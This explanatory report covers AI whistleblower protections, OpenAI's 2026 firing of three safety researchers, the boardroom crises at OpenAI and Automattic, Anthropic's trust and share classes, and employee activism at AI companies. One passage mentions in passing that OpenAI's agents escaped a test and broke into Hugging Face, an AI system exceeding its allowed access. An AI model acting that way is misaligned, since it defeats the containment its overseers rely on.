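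At least 87 percent seem to have had a moral motive, though often along with others. A third or more also bore a grudge. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to guard against flattering self-descriptions, but motives are still hard to establish from interviews and newspaper articles.

The sample can't show how often whistleblowing works, because Beri and Baker included only people whose reports had some success. Whistleblowers whom everyone ignores rarely become well known. The focus on well-known cases probably also explains why only four of the 30 people sought anonymity, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American. With only 30 cases in total, each one changes a percentage by more than three points.

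The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers. This gives a rough idea of how much a recipient has to sift through, though the figures don't show how many tips were useful, since awards can come years after a tip and some useful tips earn none. Beri and Baker argue that an office for AI whistleblowers would need enough staff to find the few serious reports. They also recommend rewards, anonymous reporting and free advice for people who are unsure whether what they have seen breaks a rule.

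### Promises of silence at OpenAI

The last of those recommendations matters in AI because many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Until 2024, OpenAI also gave departing employees a strong reason not to talk about these dangers.

OpenAI asked people who left to sign a promise never to criticise it, and warned them in its exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that spring after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign. After Vox published details in May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the clause about shares should never have existed and that he had not known of it. A few days later the company said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard papers and release former employees from theirs, except where both sides had made the promise. It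 also said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024).

A threat can keep people quiet even if nobody ever carries it out. The promise also made every earlier departure less informative, because outsiders could not tell whether a polite farewell was sincere.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what they feared broke no law. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish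 employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

That last request is the hardest for a company to accept. It would let an employee decide alone that the channels have failed and then publish the company's secrets, including ones that would help somebody misuse a model. The signatories recognised this problem and wanted to protect trade secrets, but a company would still have to trust each employee to judge what counts as a trade secret.

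### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower directive to cover breaches of its AI Act, effective August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties.

| | Whom it covers | What they can report | To whom |
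|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, and certain colleagues with authority to investigate |
| EU directive | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
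| Grassley's bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and serious dangers to public safety, health or national security | Federal authorities, Congress or their superiors |

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in *A Right to Warn*, because an employee can report a danger that breaks no other law. But the danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law.

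Under the EU directive, someone can go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The directive probably offers little to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

None of these laws would help much against a faction as such, because a group that rewrites a company's bylaws to keep itself in power might not endanger anyone or break any AI law.

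### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had parted ways with three people. It said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in work that partly involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

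All three worked on safety. One of their concerns was *monitorability*, the ability to catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Wang had returned to OpenAI in 2025 after leading a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and broken into Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

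Balesni and Korbak had been outspoken. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very glad that he was allowed to say so.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. In it, they deny leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

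They write that Korbak tried to follow the policies on outside contacts while the company was still drawing up rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni, they say, was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to an inbox for recruiting. She asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so, and the messages kept appearing among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions rumours about a board-level memo, which the three say nobody at the company ever raised with them.

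They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of continuing access for outside evaluators, avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports separate posts in which Korbak and Balesni described what the company had told them. Korbak said a security guard had walked him out, and that the only reason he was given was the way he communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. He believes the company dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni said he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

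OpenAI replied on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full. They wrote that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied dismissing the researchers for raising concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed with the letter that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable. The company would not discuss the individual cases further.

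Much of the information that would settle the dispute is still private. OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or what the additional breach was. Outsiders have not seen the policies that applied during the Hugging Face investigation, and the two sides disagree about whether those policies were clear. Outsiders also don't know whether colleagues did similar things and kept their jobs.

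OpenAI's motive is even harder to establish. The three had publicly annoyed the company shortly before it dismissed them, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes Balesni's claim that they lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interest. But the researchers' letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development, so wanting to slow down can't by itself explain why the company chose these three. They also had unusually close contact with outsiders, which fits OpenAI's account and theirs equally well.

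In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that his "leak" was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising security concerns.

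SB 53 would probably give Korbak and Balesni only partial protection, even if their version is right. California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, but not for a reason the law forbids. Warnings to their superiors about a catastrophic danger could count as protected reports. Conversations with METR probably would not, because the act does not cover reports to private nonprofits. Researchers whose managers encourage them to investigate an accident with outsiders can therefore still have little legal protection if the managers later object.

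Wang wrote that the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The company's denial does not remove that fear, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing anyone's personnel file by publishing its rules on outside contacts from August and its current ones.

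## Boards and trusts in AI companies

Korbak, Wang and Balesni could only ask OpenAI's oversight bodies to act, because they had no formal power over the company. Some AI companies have given that power to a board or a trust whose main duty is to a public purpose rather than to shareholders. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but five days later he was set to return.

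### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and put the nonprofit's board in control of it. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

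Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, and six remained. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside it.

Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. He said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously Altman's friends. He then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to suppress the matter. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted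 that he had believed some of her accounts without checking them with the people involved.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed.

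On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had not dismissed Altman over malfeasance or anything in the company's finances or safety practices. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that other directors were more open to it, and that the talks soon ended.

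Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

On Monday morning 505 of about 770 employees published a letter to the board. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. By evening more than 700 employees had signed.

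Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman would stay off the new board at first, and outside lawyers would investigate what had happened.

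### A check on Altman, or a seizure of the company

The directors' defenders say the board was doing its job. A board can hardly supervise a chief executive if it cannot trust what he tells it. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

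The other reading is that four people took a company away from the hundreds who had built it. They acted without warning, left two colleagues out of their discussions, and refused to explain themselves to the staff. Nobody outside the board had elected them or could remove them. Sutskever's testimony about waiting for a favourable majority makes the dismissal look more like a planned campaign than a response to a new discovery.

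The law firm WilmerHale finished its investigation in March 2024 and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances. The new board then returned Altman to his seat on the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and two of the three directors who had overseen the investigation had been appointed under the settlement that brought Altman back to the company.

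The dismissal does not clearly meet the test for capture. The four directors did not change any rule about who could remove them, and they already had the votes to dismiss Altman. They did remove Altman and Brockman, the two people most likely to oppose them, from the board. But a self-selecting board had governed OpenAI for years, so the dismissal did not take a vote away from the staff.

Altman's return comes closer to meeting the test. Three of the four people who had dismissed him lost their seats because his supporters demanded it, and he helped negotiate who would replace them. It still wasn't a capture, because the rules stayed the same and the new board could dismiss him too.

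OpenAI therefore gets two grades, as RubyGems did. If the four directors were the faction, the staff *reversed* their takeover. If the faction was Altman and his supporters, the board's check *failed*, although the concessions the directors won kept him off the board for more than three months.

### Why legal authority was not enough

After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four directors, and nobody had the legal right to overrule them. They could appoint any chief executive they liked, but they could not make anyone work for that person.

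Resignations usually weaken the critics who stay behind, but OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together. Microsoft had made leaving easier because it ran the computers that OpenAI's models needed and had a licence to much of the technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

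The staff also had money at stake. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Suppose an engineer could get $1 million for her shares if Altman returned, but only $100,000 if most of her colleagues left. She would be $900,000 better off if the letter worked, and she would risk little by signing because she could take the job at Microsoft if it failed. If she refused, Altman might come back and notice that her name was missing.

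Her signature would therefore be weak evidence of what she thought about the dismissal. Employees later told Business Insider that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff, but the board had no safe way to find out. Many people probably signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the directors' silence. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

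According to the staff's letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A threat to destroy the company could not sway a board that believed this. But the employees were threatening to take their work to Microsoft, which was much worse for the board. They would have built the same systems there, and the board would have had no say.

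OpenAI's directors might have kept more of the staff on their side by publishing their evidence on Friday. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that they withheld it partly to protect Murati, who had supplied much of it. By Monday, Murati had signed the letter against them. If she had explained her complaints to the staff in person, some would probably have hesitated to sign. That might still not have been enough, given the money at stake and Altman's popularity.

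### OpenAI since the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors.

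A majority of the company's directors could now dismiss Altman. If they refused, a majority of the Foundation's directors could replace them with people who would. But when the restructuring took effect, the two boards had nearly the same members, including Altman, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling their own decision as company directors.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee and attended the company's board meetings only as an observer. His committee can demand further safety measures for a model, and can stop its release even if the model meets the company's own rules. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

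The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained these terms in exchange for not opposing the restructuring. They also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI's arrangements an outside enforcer, which the directors lacked in 2023 when the staff turned against them.

The terms may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI had planned to list its shares in late 2026, but Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman said the company had postponed this to deal with safety concerns. OpenAI therefore does not yet face the full pressure the critic had in mind.

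### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between a trust and its founders. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, saying it wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

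Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed that October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Any share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust, with one share | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the founders, with one share | General matters and the other directors, with 50.1 percent of the votes | No |
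| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The same matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

The seven members of Founder LLC, the founders' company, are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

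Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can normally decide. If there is no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. All seven therefore cast about 61 percent of the total vote. Four founders who outvoted the other three would cast between 56 and 57 percent.

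Anthropic can't dilute this control by issuing more shares, and the founders can keep it after giving away most of their own shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has pledged to give away 80 percent. Founder LLC loses the Class F share if it has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the company takes the share back without paying for it after a further 450 days, so the whole process would last about a year and a half.

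Anthropic says it chose the arrangement because the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have worked together since before they left OpenAI. The arrangement also spreads power more widely than one in which a single founder has most of the votes, since Amodei needs three others to agree with him.

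Creating Class F partly meets the test for capture, because it changed who could vote the Amodeis off the board. Before the listing, common shareholders elected the two of them and preferred shareholders elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). The founders can now decide the elections for every seat that the trust does not fill. But the trust still fills a majority of the seats, and Dario Amodei can still lose his job. The company also asked existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

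### What employees can vote on

Class E sounds like a separate electorate that could help staff restrain their leaders, but the cover of Anthropic's registration statement gives no more detail than the "limited matters" in the table. Business Standard, citing a pre-filing report in The Information, describes employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

Neither description mentions choosing or removing directors. A tie-breaking vote decides the outcome only when the other voters split evenly, and staff can't use it to start anything. Anthropic's employees may also own and vote Class A shares, though the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. So far, there is no good reason to count Class E as a way for staff to stop a takeover.

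### How trustees are chosen, and how the trust could end

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Nobody outside the trust is known to have a vote on them. In this respect it resembles OpenAI's board of 2023 and the board that Pacifica's directors created in 1999. loops notes that the trust agreement was still private in early October 2026 and could contain further rules about who may serve.

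In late October four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair. The others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Of the five trustees whom Anthropic named in 2023, only Shah remained. When they left, two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, praised the company's leaders in a statement that Anthropic published. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs only in October, so half the trustees had little experience of supervising an AI company.

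Shareholders may be able to abolish the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of them. As a "failsafe", a large enough majority of shareholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the majority required was to grow over time. Fortune's June 2026 article also reports that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing required the trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares, so any way around the trustees had to be in the trust agreement.

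The founders' influence over such a vote would depend on which shares counted. Suppose the required majority were 75 percent. If Class F counted, the founders would start with 61 percent and need just over a third of the remaining votes. The other shareholders could not end the trust without them. If only Class A counted, the founders would start with about 22 percent and need roughly two thirds of the remaining votes. The other shareholders could then end the trust without the founders, but only if they were almost unanimous.

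A power to abolish the trust can protect the company from trustees who abuse their position, since nobody else can vote them out. But shareholders could also use it against trustees who had done what the trust was created to do. Before voting for an expensive delay, Fontaine and Bernanke might reasonably wonder whether shareholders would respond by abolishing the trust.

If both special classes disappeared, Anthropic would still be hard to take over quickly. According to a Reuters report on the filing, published by KSL, the board will divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms once Class F is gone. A buyer who won every election would need two years to get a majority. Staggered terms slowed the Southern Baptists in the same way.

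### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei

The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit points out. They have to work through the board, which had seven seats before the listing. The trust fills four of them. In October 2026, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, held three of those four seats, and the fourth had been empty since May.

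Suppose the trustees want Amodei out and the three other directors, who include him and his sister, do not. With the fourth seat empty, the trust's directors could at best force a tie of three to three. According to loops, the charter at that time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have one in a vote on his own job, so he could not break the tie, but a tie would still not remove him. The trustees would do better to take these steps.

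1. Fill the empty seat with someone willing to dismiss Amodei.
2. Ask the other three trust directors how they would vote.
3. Replace any who refuse.
4. Have the board vote, which should then produce a majority of four to three.

If trustees decide by majority, three of the four could do this. They would need to prepare carefully, because replacing directors would warn Amodei. The trust has a right to advance notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so it could learn of a danger in time to act.

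The founders have less formal power over Amodei's job than the trust does. Four of them could use Class F to vote him off the board, but the three directors they can elect could remove him as chief executive only if at least one of the trust's directors joined them. Public shareholders can't do this. Employees have no legal power to do it either, but they could apply pressure by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did.

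The difficult part of removing Amodei would probably come after the vote. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he lost all his formal power but returned because people loyal to him could leave. Amodei would still be one of seven people controlling half of the general vote, and the founders could still fill three board seats. Amazon and Google could offer departing staff jobs and computers, as Microsoft did in 2023. But the trustees have had years to learn from OpenAI's directors, and could publish their reasons on the first day.

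The founders also have a formal role in choosing board candidates. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on that committee. She cannot stop the trustees from electing someone the committee didn't nominate, but part-time trustees may come to rely on the candidates the company suggests.

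### Thirty-three hours at Automattic

Another technology company's board tried to remove a founder and failed even faster. Automattic owns the WordPress.com publishing service and the social network Tumblr. On 9 September 2026, its six-member board voted to put the chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on leave. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what followed.

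Mullenweg himself wrote to employees that he had voted against the decision and that the chief financial officer, Mark Davies, had conspired with three directors, Ann Dunwoody, Toni Schneider and Sue Decker. After 33 hours Mullenweg was back in control, and the three directors, Davies and the chief legal officer were gone.

Neither side has explained why the board acted or how Mullenweg reversed its decision. A person familiar with the investment firm BlackRock's stake in Automattic told Roytburg that they could not understand how he had reversed the vote. The first vote is also hard to reconstruct, because three directors are only half of a board of six. A founder with enough votes as a shareholder could replace directors who opposed him, but there is no public evidence that Mullenweg did this.

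People at the company had been arguing for two years about Mullenweg's legal fight with WP Engine, a firm that hosts WordPress sites. Roytburg reports that 159 employees left over it, so many of the people who would have supported the directors in September were probably already gone. At OpenAI, staff had brought Altman back with a public letter whose signatures anyone could count. Mullenweg returned too quickly for a similar campaign to have been the obvious cause.

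Based on public information, this case also gets two grades. If the directors were a faction, Mullenweg *reversed* their takeover. If they were checking a leader whose conduct endangered the company, they *failed*, and the three who had tried to restrain him lost their seats. OpenAI's directors got an investigation and a say in who replaced them, but Automattic's are not known to have gained anything.

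### Powers that leaders have had to face

A power is better established once someone has used it against a leader who resisted. Most of the powers in these three companies have not been tested in this way.

| Power | Known use by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive | Used in 2023 and undone in five days |
| The OpenAI Foundation replaces the company's directors to overrule them | None |
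| OpenAI's safety committee stops a release that management wants | None |
| Anthropic's trust elects directors | Used several times, with no public conflict |
| Anthropic's trust removes a director, or its directors dismiss the chief executive | None |
| Anthropic's shareholders end the trust | None |
| Anthropic's founders use Class F, or its employees use Class E | None, as both are new |
| Automattic's board puts the chief executive on leave | Used in 2026 and undone in 33 hours |

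The trust's elections show that it can fill seats on the board, but not what its directors would do in a dispute. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next model does not show this either, because Amodei announced the delay himself. The trust would be tested if he wanted to go ahead and its directors thought the model was too dangerous.

Boards often push out chief executives, and the ones who stay out get less attention than those who return within the week, so the reversals at OpenAI and Automattic don't prove that boards can't remove founders. In 2017, for example, Uber's largest investors forced out its founder, Travis Kalanick, and he did not get the job back. Those investors held a large share of Uber's votes, while OpenAI's directors were relying on a legal right that neither the company's investors nor most of its staff wanted them to use.

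## What AI researchers' bargaining power has changed

OpenAI's staff had no vote on who ran the company in November 2023, but they got their chief executive back by threatening to leave. AI researchers have also used their bargaining power against military contracts, political donations and their employers' lobbying, and have won some of these disputes. The results seem to depend more on how much the company stood to lose by giving in than on how many people signed a letter.

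### Why companies listen to researchers

AI companies have trouble replacing their best researchers because so few people can do the work. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025, a venture capitalist repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but standout researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. Later in 2025, companies competing for the same people offered a few of them hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

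These researchers can also leave to work for a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation to keep top researchers.

A shared culture makes it easier for researchers to act together. Many AI companies began as research labs whose scientists valued openness. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites Haydn Belfield's view that this culture and the shortage of talent both helped earlier campaigns by AI workers. Companies also let researchers say a great deal in public, including on X, so people who object can find one another and outsiders can hear them. This permission has limits, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute.

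An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this power. Suppose that 20 researchers will leave if their company signs a contract. Each departure costs the company $10 million before it finds a replacement, and bad publicity costs another $50 million. Signing would cost the company $250 million, so it should turn down a contract worth $100 million but accept one worth $1 billion. If rivals sign similar contracts, researchers have less reason to move. If only four left, the cost would fall to $90 million, and the company should accept both contracts.

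### Military contracts

In 2017 Google started work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

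Google gave its employees most of what they had asked for, but the Pentagon still got its software. As the journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Palantir took over the contract. Google had also given up little. Its revenue that year was over $130 billion, while leaked emails put the contract's initial value at $15 million, though executives hoped for much more later.

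In early 2025, less than seven years after adopting the principles, Google dropped the section that prohibited applications "likely to cause harm". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, denied that this was a compromise to let him keep pursuing advanced AI. He said the geopolitical situation had become more uncertain and companies needed to work with governments.

Google treated protesters very differently in 2024. Some employees occupied offices to demand that it end a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google fired 50 employees and kept the contract. It accused the protesters of disrupting their colleagues' work, which signing the Maven letter had not done. But the contract was also worth far more than Maven had been at first, and Google evidently thought it could manage without the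 people it fired.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept much broader military use of their models. Anthropic refused to sign without guarantees that the military would not use Anthropic's technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation previously reserved for companies tied to hostile governments. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models "for domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". Later, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work.

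Neither letter stopped the contracts. Lovely reports that Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use", and lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX among the other companies that made deals.

The employees had less support within Google than in 2018. The Maven signers made up nearly 5 percent of the workforce, while 1,000 people were only about half a percent of it in 2026. Refusing had also become riskier for Google, since the government had just shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. A researcher who objected could still apply to Anthropic, but Google and OpenAI seem to have expected few to leave.

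Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence of staff power than it looks, because its leaders wanted to refuse too. Clearer evidence comes from Curi's report that Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's later efforts to settle with the Pentagon.

### The 25 million dollars Greg Brockman kept

The best-documented success for OpenAI's staff concerned the personal political spending of the company's president, Greg Brockman. In August 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI. It is a *super PAC*, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

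Brockman and his wife Anna gave the super PAC $25 million and pledged another $25 million for 2026. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Brockman said the donations served OpenAI's mission and that a few politicians deserved help for backing AI when it was unpopular. Some of his colleagues accepted that the company had to deal with politicians but thought these sums went far beyond what its business required, according to *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of reporting by Wired in February 2026. Brockman acknowledged the disagreement and said the company had never been unanimous.

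In May employees took their complaint to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team. One of them told Transformer that the meeting was tense and that staff pressed Lehane to explain how the company was connected to the super PAC (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

On 1 June OpenAI published a statement that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had previewed for employees (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never given money to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. Transformer reported that employees were pleased, but was itself sceptical because one of the super PAC's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

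Some employees also spent their own money opposing Brockman's side. Leading the Future put $6 million into opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who supported AI safety laws and was running for Congress. Two OpenAI employees gave a total of $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supported him, and a third gave $200,000 to another group, Dream NYC, according to Mission Local. By July, seven current employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 (Fearn 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

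The donors gave less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, so their money could hardly have changed the balance of spending. But they gave it publicly, under their own names, which made their objection more convincing than an anonymous complaint. Their colleagues could also see that they would not be the first to object.

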